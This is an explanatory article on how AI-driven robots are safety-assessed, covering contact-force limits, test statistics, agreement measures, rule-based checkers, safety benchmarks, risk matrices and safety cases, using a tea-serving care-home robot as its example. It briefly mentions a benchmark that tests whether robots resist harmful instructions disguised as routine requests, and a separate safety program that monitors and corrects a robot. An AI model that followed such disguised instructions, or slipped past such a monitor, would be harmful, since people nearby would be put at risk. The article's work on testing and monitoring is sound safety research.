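# Human judgement in the safety assessment of AI robots: combining measurements with qualitative assessment

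## What a robot safety assessment is and where people judge

A robot safety assessment is the process of finding a robot's hazards, testing the robot and deciding whether its risk is acceptable. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving arm or a hot surface. Risk combines the severity of a possible harm with its probability. Manufacturers, certifiers and the organisations that buy robots take part in these assessments. People have assessed factory machinery this way for decades.

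The evidence comes from instruments and people. Instruments measure quantities such as the force of a contact, the distance a robot needs to stop and the number of failures in a thousand attempts. People judge which hazards matter, how serious an event was and whether a movement looked dangerous. Anyone whose judgement enters the assessment is an assessor, whether a safety engineer or a care-home resident who tried the robot for an afternoon. Specialists disagree about how much the verdict should depend on each source, and robots that learn their behaviour have made this disagreement harder to avoid.

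### Why learned behaviour is harder to assess

A conventional factory arm follows a program written by an engineer. An assessor can read the program, work out every position the arm will reach and fence off the whole area. Most working robots are still of this kind. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, most of them single-purpose machines that repeatedly paint cars or assemble circuit boards.

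An AI robot's movements come wholly or partly from a policy, a program that turns sensor readings and instructions into movements. Developers train the policy on data, which produces a huge set of numerical weights. There is no written description of what the robot will do when a cup is wet or a sleeve is in the way, so assessors can't look it up.

AI robots often combine several learned parts. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common three-part design for humanoids, in which one AI model interprets camera images and instructions, a second learned model produces commands, and a controller turns the commands into coordinated motion. The paper's own system drops the second model and lets a general-purpose model call on a library of ready-made skills. With this system, a humanoid tidied a kitchen it had never seen and responded to the request "I forgot my medicine, can you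 get it for me?" The request doesn't specify which medicine, where it is or what to do if the bottle is open. The robot has to work these things out, and an assessor has to judge how it will do so.

McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, trace the difficulty of assessing the safety of autonomous systems to open surroundings and loosely defined goals, as well as to machine learning. They compare these systems with the Docklands Light Railway in London, whose trains have long run without human control and have a good safety record. Barriers keep people off the railway's tracks and signals control the traffic, but a robot in a home or a hospital has no such protection. People given a vague goal fill in the details from a lifetime of context, and a machine that takes over the task has to fill them in without that understanding. McDermid and colleagues conclude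 that the older safety methods need additions, not that they have failed.

Robots are improving fast. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest robot model, and in a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), the best general-purpose language model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 simulated episodes of household and light industrial work.

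Neither figure measures safety. The factory figure is a job completion rate, and Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A rate of 96% could come from 24 successes in 25 trials or 2,400 in 2,500. Artificial Analysis mostly defines success by where things end up. For the shelf task, the box must rest on the target shelf with the robot's hands away from it, so a robot that hit a bystander with the box on the way could still succeed. The walking task is closer to a safety test because the robot must reach its goal without moving a package, which every model managed every time. A low success rate can also make a robot seem more dangerous than it is. The models got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, but an assessor can learn almost nothing from that about whether anyone nearby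 would have been hurt.

Alongside the new model, Google DeepMind published a benchmark that is closer to a safety test. It measures whether robots resist harmful instructions disguised as routine requests. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), the company presented it as a test of that one kind of resistance, not as a broad measure of robot safety.

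### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose a care home wants a robot that brings cups of tea to its residents. The robot takes a full cup from a trolley, carries it to someone in an armchair and lets go once the person is holding it. Rachman and colleagues imagine humanoids doing this and many other jobs in care homes in 2036.

The assessors start by defining what the robot is for, where it will work and around whom. Much of the outcome depends on this description of intended use. McDermid and colleagues point out that the same humanoid could work in a retirement home or a factory, with different hazards in each. Someone has to judge whether "residents" includes people with dementia who may grab the arm, people with a tremor, and visiting grandchildren. A narrow description makes testing easier, but everyday use soon falls outside it. McDermid and colleagues think it unrealistic to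 assume that an autonomous system will always stay within its intended conditions, and one of the eight phases of their assessment method deals with what happens when it leaves them. The general-purpose model in HomeBody is also replaceable, so a care home could swap in a newer one, and someone would have to judge whether it still counted as the robot that passed the assessment.

The assessors next list the hazards. Obvious ones include hot tea, an arm moving near a face, and the robot falling on someone. A less obvious hazard is giving an ordinary cup of tea to a resident who has trouble swallowing and can safely drink only thickened liquids. The resident could choke even if the handover went perfectly, and a force sensor would not detect the danger. A nurse would think of this at once, but a robotics engineer might not. McDermid and colleagues argue that in surroundings this complicated,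 assessors can realistically find hazards only by working through one scenario after another, which leaves them to judge when they have enough scenarios. Memory is an unreliable guide here. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of aircraft maintenance, where a recent minor incident can draw attention away from rarer problems that would do more damage. The assessors then estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, often by placing it on a grid called a risk matrix.

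Assessors also have to choose metrics and thresholds. For the tea robot, they might record the volume spilled, the temperature of the drink and the peak force of any contact. Standards already set limits for some contact forces, but they give less guidance on other measurements. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the adaptation of key safety standards lags behind the technology, so people have to set some thresholds themselves. Artificial Analysis, for example, allows a robot to spill up to 5% of the water when it makes coffee and up to 20% when it waters plants. These limits are sensible for a benchmark of skill, but applying the 5% limit to a 200 ml cup of tea would allow a 10 ml spill. That would be a nuisance on a tray, but it could burn a frail person with thin skin if it landed on their lap. The measured volume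 is the same in both cases, so a person has to judge whether it is tolerable.

Then the team runs the tests. Each recorded attempt at the task, real or simulated, is called a rollout. The news outlet 智东西 reported in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) that, in a similar task, Gemini Robotics 2.5 took down a hanging cup and set it on a table in 75% of attempts, up from 29% for the earlier model. A care home would want a far higher success rate, but even a robot with a high rate can make many mistakes if it moves often. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 mistakes a day.

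Both the number and the variety of rollouts matter. Someone has to choose the rooms, the lighting, the cups and the behaviour of the person in the chair. No responsible team will test an unproven robot with scalding tea on an 85-year-old, so they will use lukewarm water and healthy volunteers, or a simulation. They must then judge how far the results apply to people who are slower to react and easier to injure.

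Spilled volume can be scored mechanically, but other parts of what happened in a rollout require judgement. Suppose the cup arrives full and nothing touches anyone, but on the way the robot's elbow passes a few centimetres from the volunteer's eye. The rollout is a success by every metric on the list. One assessor watching the video may call it a near miss, while another may say the volunteer was never in danger because the arm was slowing down. Both are making qualitative judgements, which are conclusions, in words or on a rating scale, that no instrument supplies.

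The team has to weigh different kinds of evidence together. Suppose the spill figures are comfortably under the threshold, the contact forces are fine, two of the five assessors are worried about the elbow, and the volunteers mostly liked the robot. The test data can't establish how many clean handovers would offset one elbow near an eye. Many safety engineers set out their reasoning in a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Writing the argument down lets others criticise how the evidence was weighed, but someone still has to decide how much weight each finding gets.

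In the last step, the manufacturer, a certifier, a regulator or the manager of the care home decides whether the risk is acceptable. They may approve the robot with conditions, such as putting lids on the cups or using it only while a member of staff is in the room. This is a value judgement that depends on what the residents gain, what would happen to them without the robot (hurried staff also spill tea) and who bears the harm if the assessors were wrong. More testing can improve the estimate of the risk, but people still have to judge how much risk a resident should have to live with.

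### Numbers that are still opinions

An objective metric, such as peak contact force, is a quantity obtained by a fixed procedure that does not ask for an assessor's opinion. A rating of 7 out of 10 for "how safe was that handover?" is quantitative but not objective, because it expresses an opinion as a number. An average of 7.35 from twenty people's ratings is still a summary of their opinions, so sorting evidence into numbers and words does not separate objective results from judgements.

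This confusion arises easily because opinion scores are so common. Bach and colleagues found that researchers who study how people interact with AI in safety-critical industries rely most on subjective measures such as users' perceptions, trust and attitudes. Asking people is a reasonable way to measure perceived safety, meaning how safe they feel near the robot. The mistake is to use a high score for perceived safety to argue that the robot is unlikely to hurt anybody.

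Objective metrics can also fall short, because they can be reliable without being valid. Measurements are reliable if repeated assessments of the same thing agree, and valid to the extent that they capture what they are meant to capture, which here is actual danger. A sensor in the robot's gripper can record contact force to a fraction of a newton and give identical readings every time the team repeats the test, yet miss any contact at the elbow.

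Human assessors' judgements can also be reliable without being valid. Two assessors who both treat slow movement as safe will agree with each other, and both will pass a robot that slowly pins a resident against the back of a chair. High reliability therefore doesn't establish validity. But when two assessors give the same rollout opposite labels, at least one of them is wrong, so low reliability does count against validity.

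### How to measure agreement

Reliability is the easier of the two to check, since it requires only that two people assess the same rollouts independently. Even so, the obvious statistic, the percentage of rollouts on which they agree, is badly misleading for safety work. Suppose two assessors each label 100 rollouts of the tea robot as safe or unsafe:

| | B: safe | B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
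| **A: safe** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **A: unsafe** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 rollouts out of 100, which sounds excellent. But both of them call 90% of rollouts safe, and two people who handed out labels at random at that rate would agree most of the time too. Both would say "safe" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and "unsafe" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa, the best-known measure of chance-corrected agreement, removes that part:

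kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. These two assessors achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The table shows that they agreed on only 5 of the 15 rollouts that at least one of them labelled unsafe. A safety assessor cares most about those 15.

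If assessor B labelled every rollout safe without watching any of the videos, B would still agree with A on 90 of the 100 rollouts. Chance agreement would then also be 90%, so kappa would drop to zero.

The same raw agreement gives a very different kappa depending on how common the unsafe label is, which matters when dangerous events are rare. If the assessors had called half the rollouts unsafe and still disagreed on 10, split evenly, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. Comparing kappas from two different sets of tests is therefore risky. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, can be used with more than two assessors and with missing labels. For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the rollouts rather than from differences between assessors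 or noise.

All of these measure reliability. If A and B both missed a hazard in the 85 rollouts they agreed were safe, kappa would not show it.

Specialists disagree about which source of evidence should determine the verdict. Some would rely on measurements, because a fixed procedure should give the same result whoever carries it out. Others would leave the decision to experts, who can recognise a hazard that nobody thought to measure. A third group gives most weight to ratings by the people who watch or meet the robot, because those people have to share a room with it. A fourth group would use automated judges, which are AI models that watch a rollout and score it in place of a person, because they can get through far more rollouts than any human panel.

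## The case for letting measurements decide

Suppose the tea robot fails its assessment because its hand hit a test arm with a force of 310 newtons (N), above the limit of 280 N. The manufacturer can check the sensor's calibration, repeat the test in another laboratory or argue that the limit is wrong. If the robot fails because two of five assessors disliked the way its elbow moved, the manufacturer has much less to check, and five other assessors might have passed the robot.

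One argument for letting measurements decide is that outsiders can repeat, audit and contest a fixed test, and its result doesn't depend on who runs it. A team that has spent a year on a robot may also want to approve it, and a limit set before the tests is harder to adjust in the robot's favour than an impression formed afterwards. People still use judgement to choose the limits, but they can do so once, in public, before anyone knows which robots will pass.

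### Contact limits that began as reports of pain

Physical tests are the most established kind of measurement. According to *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021), safety measures for industrial robots must either prevent collisions or keep collision force and pressure below set limits.

To prevent a collision, the robot has to detect a person in time. Assessors can place a standard test piece, such as a cylinder that stands in for a leg, in front of the robot and record whether the scanner detects it. They can also measure how long the robot takes to stop and how far it travels while stopping. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second and the robot needs half a second to detect them and stop, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time. The scanner therefore has to detect them at a distance of at least 0.8 metres plus the robot's own stopping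 distance.

A robot that hands people cups can't always keep its distance, so it also needs contact limits. The best-known limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016 for robots that share a workspace with people. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, the specification does not allow unintended contact to go beyond the onset of pain, and it treats even slight injuries as unacceptable.

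No instrument can detect the onset of pain, so researchers had to ask people. Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014), in *Kollaborierende Roboter*, tested 100 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 66, including 40 metalworkers, at the University of Mainz. A jig held each volunteer still, according to *Pain threshold map* from DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance body that funded the work. A machine then pressed a probe with rounded edges against 29 places on the body, steadily increasing the force until the volunteer felt pain. The team made 12,047 measurements over three rounds, which left ten people with 16 minor bruises in total.

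The force gauge was objective, but it recorded the force at which each volunteer decided that pressure had become pain. At the pad of the index finger, the median threshold was 58 N, but a tenth of the volunteers felt pain at 35 N or less and another tenth only at 102 N or more. At the jaw muscle, the median was 15 N. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference.

The pain reports from a hundred volunteers can't determine where in the range the limit should lie. If it were set at the median, contact at the limit would hurt about half of them. Muttray and colleagues left the decision to the standards committee, so the resulting limits depend on both the pain reports and the committee's judgement about how to use them. Once the limits are set, an assessor only has to compare a sensor reading with the limit.

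The Mainz team studied slow pressing, whereas many collisions are brief blows. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstructed how the specification gets from one to the other. For contacts shorter than half a second, it sets the limits at no less than twice the slow-pressing values. It then converts force into a speed limit by treating the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring, the soft tissue, between them. The energy in the spring at its greatest compression has to come from the robot's motion, which gives a maximum speed before impact:

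v_max = (F_max / √k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

Here F_max is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the tissue, and m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. With a limit of 280 N, a stiffness of 75,000 N per metre, and effective masses of 10 kg for the robot and 5.6 kg for the person's arm, the robot may move at about 0.54 metres per second. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) used the same force limit and arm mass in its experiments, and treated 0.5 metres per second as borderline because the robot would exceed the limit at that speed in some positions.

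If a table traps the arm so that it can't recoil, m_H becomes effectively infinite and the permitted speed in this example drops to 0.32 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues note that the specification doesn't model this case separately, and they recommend using the lower speed when a body part can't move away. They also criticise the specification's shortcut of estimating the robot's effective mass as half the moving mass plus the payload. The shortcut often slows robots more than necessary, but in some positions it underestimates the mass and permits a dangerous speed. Because the whole calculation is public, engineers can find errors like these and argue about them.

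The limits are still in force. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, ISO's main standard for installing industrial robots, includes the contact limits unchanged as Annex M, according to Zanella and colleagues. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that ISO/TS 15066 will eventually become a separate standard. Researchers have also gathered better data on impacts. For example, in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, Park, Han and colleagues (2019) measured pain in 90 Korean men with a purpose-built collision device.

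These numbers have a more basic problem in a care home. Muttray and colleagues warn that their results can't readily be applied to people who are ill, and nobody in their study was over 66. ISO 10218-2 does not cover access by the public or by non-working adults (ISO, 2025). A tea robot could meet every limit and still bruise an 85-year-old. Supporters of measurement can answer that this gap is known and that repeating the study with older volunteers would fill it.

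### How much a clean test record proves

Force tests measure only how hard a robot hits someone. To estimate how often it will do so, assessors have to count failures over far more trials than they might intuitively expect.

Suppose the robot has the same probability p of failing on every movement. The chance that it completes n independent movements without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

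(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1%, the same rate as Rachman and colleagues' 100 mistakes a day in 10,000 movements. A robot with that failure rate would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing a 300-movement test without a failure.

To lower the bound to one failure a day, the team would need 30,000 movements without a failure. To lower it to one failure in a million movements, they would need 3 million, which is 300 days of normal operation. A single failure in n movements raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

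Tests beside real people are much smaller than this. In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had two-armed robots sort waste and pack boxes next to a person, and failed any trial in which the robot hit the person or something the person was holding. They ran 20 trials for each combination of task, model and training data. Even 20 trials without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of 14%.

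The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Song and colleagues used the same human operator for all 20 trials in a set and, for waste sorting, repeated five starting layouts four times each. This makes comparisons between policies fair, but it shows less about how a policy would perform with other people and in other rooms than trials with 20 different people would. Once the policy is updated, the old trials are evidence about a different robot. Bayesian methods let assessors carry over some of that evidence, but assessors have to justify how much.

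### Rules that a computer checks on every rollout

Engineers have to define a failure before they can count failures. They can do this in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true and when. For example, a rule might require that the robot's elbow always stays at least 10 cm from a person's face, or that the arm stops within half a second of touching someone. A computer can then check every rollout against the rule.

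The computer can also measure by how much the robot kept or broke the rule. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour, calls this number the satisfaction margin. It is positive if the rollout satisfies the rule and negative if it doesn't. For the elbow rule, the margin at each moment is the distance to the face minus 10 cm, and the margin for the whole rollout is the lowest of these values. If the elbow's closest distance to the face is 14 cm, the margin is +4 cm, and if it is 7 cm, the margin is −3 cm. For a rule that something must happen at least once, the computer takes the highest value instead of the lowest.

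The two assessors who disagreed about whether the elbow was a near miss would then no longer have to argue about what happened. They could still disagree about whether 10 cm is the right distance.

Assessors can also use margins to tell when a pass mark is arbitrary. In *SPECOLA*, Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) examined simulated rollouts in which a robot had to put a chocolate pudding in a basket. One rollout passed by 0.056 mm and another failed by 14.9 mm, although the pudding ended up in much the same place, just inside the basket. In a task with two mugs, one policy failed five times out of 50, always by less than 4 mm, although both mugs were on their plates as instructed in all five cases. They found these cases by using the margins to choose which videos to watch.

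Engineers can apply rules while the robot is moving, too. Wan and colleagues describe a safety layer, designed by Thumm and Althoff, that lets an arm move only if it could stop completely before a nearby person could enter its range. The layer then checks stopping distance for every action, instead of assessors testing it once.

A rule is useful only if the computer applies it as a sensible person would. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SAFESTAGE*, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks, each with at least one safe solution and a more direct unsafe one. In one task, the robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate, but the can is holding up a bottle. If the robot simply grabs the can, the bottle falls, yet an ordinary success check passes the attempt because the can reaches the plate.

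SafeStage's automatic evaluators use the simulator's exact record of positions, contacts and speeds, which the robot can't access. In the coffee-can task, the evaluator marks a rollout as unsafe if the robot starts to move the can before the bottle is safe. Other evaluators check for hazards while the robot is moving, such as a carried dumbbell passing too close to a pair of glasses. To avoid false alarms, they ignore contacts that are weaker than 0.1 N or last a single frame. To catch hazards that appear afterwards, such as an object sliding or falling, the simulation runs for another five seconds with the robot held still.

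Human reviewers then watched videos of 240 rollouts and labelled each one safe or unsafe without seeing the automatic result. The evaluators reached 95.81% precision, meaning that reviewers agreed with that share of their "unsafe" verdicts. Their recall was 98.77%, meaning that they caught that share of the rollouts that reviewers called unsafe. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

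| | Reviewers: unsafe | Reviewers: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator: unsafe** | 160 | 7 |
| **Evaluator: safe** | 2 | 71 |

Cohen's kappa for this table is about 0.91, so the agreement is far above chance. But the reviewers had each task's safety requirement in front of them while they watched, so the result shows that the programs apply a written rule much as people do. It can't show whether people without the rule would have noticed the same danger or a different one. Luo and colleagues call the exercise a visual consistency check, partly because brief contacts are hard to see on video.

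### Robots that succeed unsafely

Automatic rules let researchers score safety separately from task success across thousands of rollouts, and the two scores are very different. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety rules to two popular simulated benchmarks without changing the tasks. Its limits include 200 N for contact forces, 15° of tilt for an object in transit and 5 mm of movement for objects the robot should leave alone. The limits come from outside references, such as safety standards and hardware specifications, so the tested robots' behaviour couldn't influence them.

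Fifteen policies each succeeded in more than 90% of their tabletop tasks but broke a safety rule in 18–28% of rollouts. In the kitchen tasks, policies broke a rule in 38–56% of successful rollouts. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate in the kitchen but ranked sixth out of nine for safety.

A robot that fails at a task has not necessarily been cautious. Across both benchmarks, Fan and colleagues found violations in 58% of failed rollouts and 22% of successful ones. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) similarly reports that weaker models fail more dangerously rather than more conservatively.

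The gap was wider still in SafeStage, where 70.84% of successful rollouts were unsafe. Luo and colleagues added a general reminder to work safely, which barely changed the figure (69.98%). When they described the specific hazard in the instruction, the success rate fell from 33.74% to 22.02%, and 73.16% of the remaining successes were unsafe. More varied training data helps somewhat, according to *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), but doesn't close the gap.

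None of these percentages estimates how often a robot would hurt someone. Luo and colleagues built a trap into every task. Fan and colleagues' scenes contain no people, and a robot can break one of their rules by nudging a salt shaker 6 mm. In one kitchen task, every successful rollout by every policy broke a rule, which may mean that the rule doesn't suit the task. The simulator also calculates brief impacts imprecisely. In a small trial on a real arm, 4 of the 26 successful rollouts were also unsafe, but the trial covered only two of the eight types of rule.

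Comparisons between policies are more trustworthy than the absolute rates. When Fan and colleagues moderately tightened or loosened their limits, the top-ranked policy stayed the same in 72 of 90 comparisons. But the ranking also depends on what they count. A pass-or-fail rule treats a 201 N contact and a 500 N impact alike, so they added a severity score. In the kitchen, a policy called π0 had the fewest unsafe successes, partly because it rarely succeeded, but the worst severity score. Its successor, π0.5, had more unsafe successes but the mildest violations. The measurements describe both policies precisely, but someone still has to decide whether frequent small violations are worse than rare large ones.

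### Hazards that nobody specified

The main objection to letting measurements decide is that a metric covers only the hazards that somebody thought to specify. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that closeness to people, heat damage and actual spills would need extra signals and new rules. Those are the main hazards for a robot that carries hot tea to people in armchairs, so it could get a perfect score on all eight types of rule and still scald someone.

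The problem is worse in real buildings. Wan and colleagues conclude that rule-based checks can give strong guarantees only if the rules, the estimates of where everything is and the assumptions about physics fit the task. A simulator has the exact position of a resident's face, but in a care home a camera has to estimate it, and the elbow rule is useless if a blanket or a raised newspaper hides the face.

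Developers can also train a robot to satisfy the rules. Fan and colleagues used their own safety labels to retrain π0.5 on one set of tasks, and the share of rollouts that obeyed every rule rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%. This is an improvement on the listed hazards, but the scores don't measure whether unlisted hazards became more or less common.

Supporters of measurement reply that specifications can be refined. Mensah and Kress-Gazit give a small example, in which they tested two policies on a task that involved turning on a stove. Their rule, based on ISO/TS 15066, was that no contact force on the robot should exceed 140 N. The policies broke it in 42 of 49 and 47 of 50 successful rollouts, every time while a finger was pressing the stove button. Because the rule didn't distinguish a brief jab from a sustained push, the researchers changed it to require that force stay below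 280 N at all times and that any force above 140 N drop back within half a second. The violations fell to 15 of 49 and 12 of 50, and those that remained were long presses or sharp spikes.

A team could do the same after an accident. If a robot catches a resident's sleeve, engineers can write a rule about sleeves and run it on every stored rollout to find out how often the robot had nearly caught one before. Last year's panel couldn't tell them this if its members hadn't noticed the sleeves. Other manufacturers can adopt the rule, and it stays in the specification after the engineers who wrote it retire.

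This is a good answer for hazards that show up in the recorded data. But if the team never recorded the temperature of the tea, no new rule can identify the cups that were too hot. Learning from incidents also requires someone to be hurt, or nearly hurt, before the rule exists, and somebody has to connect the injury with the robot. If a resident chokes on tea that should have been thickened, the home may record only a medical event, and then nobody will write the rule.

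## The case for expert judgement

Safety engineers who defend expert judgement argue that measurements mean little until people have decided what could go wrong and how much risk is acceptable. For example, an engineer cannot write a rule about sleeves until somebody realises that a robot could catch one. After the tests, people must also judge whether the team ran the right ones. These engineers support force tests and failure counts, and many run such tests for a living, but they argue that sensor readings cannot settle these questions.

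The experts need not all be engineers, and the tea robot's assessment team includes a nurse. Defenders of expert judgement want the team to follow a procedure that requires its members to write down their reasoning, rather than simply vote on their impressions.

### Risk assessment under ISO 12100

For machines, that procedure usually comes from ISO 12100, ISO's general standard on risk assessment and safe design. The standard gives the order of work, and the assessors supply the content. It contains no force limits like those in ISO/TS 15066.

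They begin with the limits of the machine: what it is for, who will use it, how much space it needs and how long its parts will last. These limits have to include misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. For example, anyone who has worked in a care home would expect a resident to hang a handbag on the robot's arm.

The next step is hazard identification, which covers the machine's whole life from delivery to disposal. For example, a cleaner who wipes the gripper while the robot is on standby could get a finger trapped, and repeated trials of the robot serving tea would not reveal that hazard, however many were run.

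Assessors can use a structured method to look for hazards. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) mentions projects on quarrying machinery and collaborative factory robots that used one such method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Analysts take each command in the system and ask how it could cause harm if it came at the wrong time, lasted too long or too short a time, never came, or came when it shouldn't have. For example, the tea robot has a command to let go of the cup. If the robot lets go before the resident has a grip, the tea spills. If it never lets go, the resident may tug at a full cup. If it opens its fingers too slowly, the cup may tip. The method makes it harder to overlook a hazard, but people still have to work out how each command could cause harm.

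The assessors then estimate the risk of each hazard from the severity of the possible harm and its probability. ISO 12100 divides the probability into how much people are exposed to the hazard, how likely the hazardous event is, and how far a person could avoid or limit the harm. Avoidance depends heavily on who is in the room. A healthy adult can step back from a slow-moving robot arm, while someone asleep in an armchair can't.

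In the evaluation step, the assessors decide whether the risk is low enough. If it isn't, engineers following the standard should first try to remove the hazard through design, then add guards or protective devices, and rely on warnings and instructions only for the risk that remains. After each change the assessors repeat the process, partly because a fix can introduce a new hazard. A lid on the cup reduces spills, for example, but it also hides the steam, so a resident may not notice that the tea is too hot to drink.

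### One hazard on a risk matrix

ISO 12100 doesn't prescribe a way to combine the estimates. A companion document, ISO/TR 14121-2, describes several, including the risk matrix. A care home might use this one:

| | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severe harm** | Medium | High | High |
| **Moderate harm** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Minor harm** | Low | Low | Medium |

Suppose the home accepts low risks, accepts medium risks with conditions and rejects high risks. "Unlikely" means less than once in ten years in this home, "possible" means between once in ten years and once a year, and "likely" means more than once a year.

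The hazard is a serious burn from spilled tea, which the team rates as severe. The robot will serve 40 cups a day, or 14,600 a year. The team estimates that one handover in 10,000 will end with tea in somebody's lap, and that 19 of every 20 such spills will cause no serious burn, because the resident moves, a blanket soaks up the tea or a carer gets there in time. The expected number of serious burns is then:

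14,600 × 1/10,000 × 1/20 ≈ 0.073 a year, or one in about 14 years

That is unlikely, so the risk is medium and the home can use the robot with conditions.

Now the nurse points out that several residents can't pull away or call for help. She thinks 2 spills in 20 would cause a serious burn, which doubles the expected number of serious burns to 0.146 a year, or about one every seven years. The hazard moves from "unlikely" to "possible" and the risk becomes high, so the home rejects the robot, although nobody has changed it or run another test.

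More testing would settle only part of this. By the 3/n rule, the team would need 30,000 handovers without a spill, or about two years of service, to support a spill rate of one in 10,000. Even then, it would not know how many spills cause serious burns, and it can't ethically test that on frail people. Hospital records might help, but someone would have to judge how closely those patients resemble the home's residents.

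The matrix is crude. It gives one burn in nine years the same label as one in two years, while the difference between seven years and 14 changes the verdict. Analysts often disagree about where a hazard belongs. But the manufacturer can see which estimate caused its robot to fail, and can challenge the nurse's figure or change the design. If the robot serves the tea cool enough to reduce the worst likely burn from severe to moderate, the risk drops back to medium.

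### Safety cases and independent assessors

A matrix deals with hazards one at a time, but a home robot also has to be judged as a whole. Safety engineers make that judgement in a safety case, which is an argument that the robot is safe. Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who works on automated vehicles, gives a definition in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025) that limits the argument to one particular use in one particular setting.

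The tea robot's safety case might begin with the claim that it can serve hot drinks in the lounge, with a carer present, at an acceptable risk. Narrower claims support it, for example that the team has found the significant hazards, that the robot releases a cup only when someone is holding it, and that a carer can stop the arm. Each claim needs its own evidence. Spill trials support the claim about release, while a review by nurses supports the claim about hazards. Some engineers also put a number on their confidence in the claims.

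Setting the argument out this way exposes its assumptions. If all the trials used lidded cups, the argument holds only while the home uses them too. Koopman also asks who or what handles a departure from the specified environment. For the tea robot, this might happen when the carer is called away or a visitor moves the armchairs.

The manufacturer usually writes the safety case, and it wants to sell the robot. An independent assessor's job is to look for flaws in the argument. The assessor might notice that half the trials used an older version of the policy, or that nobody on the hazard review had ever worked with people who have dementia. Under IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, a different person may be enough when the potential consequences are less serious, but the most serious consequences require an assessor from a separate organisation.

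Independence also matters because assessors depend on what the company shows them. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The car stopped, then dragged the person 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. Even a careful expert who saw only the first part could have reached the wrong conclusion. Koopman (2023) listed a lack of independent technical oversight and "huge pressure for aggressive deployments" among the ethical problems of automated vehicles.

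Regulators expect a safety case to include much that test scores don't cover. On 2 September 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies met engineers at the University of Manchester to discuss robots that inspect railways, nuclear sites, underwater structures and fire-prone areas. The six bodies were the Health and Safety Executive, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the Rail Safety and Standards Board, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the Environment Agency and the Civil Aviation Authority. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports their answers but not which body gave each one.

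The participants wanted plenty of testing, in simulation and in the real world, in restricted areas before wider use. They also wanted evidence of a kind that no test rig produces:

- a systematic hazard analysis, begun early in the design
- an explicit list of assumptions about the robot and its surroundings
- a record of the alternative designs the team considered, to show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable
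- measures against misuse by operators that the team could foresee
- proof that a human operator can step in when needed

The amount of evidence should also be proportionate to the complexity of the robot's function. Someone has to judge what is proportionate and what is reasonably practicable.

A more technical expectation was that testing should show that the AI and the safety systems are independent of each other. In the workshop's nuclear example, a wheeled robot photographs a room containing radioactive material while a separate safety program monitors the robot and corrects it if it breaks a safety rule. Engineers can prove mathematically that this small program follows its specification, which they can't do for a large learned policy.

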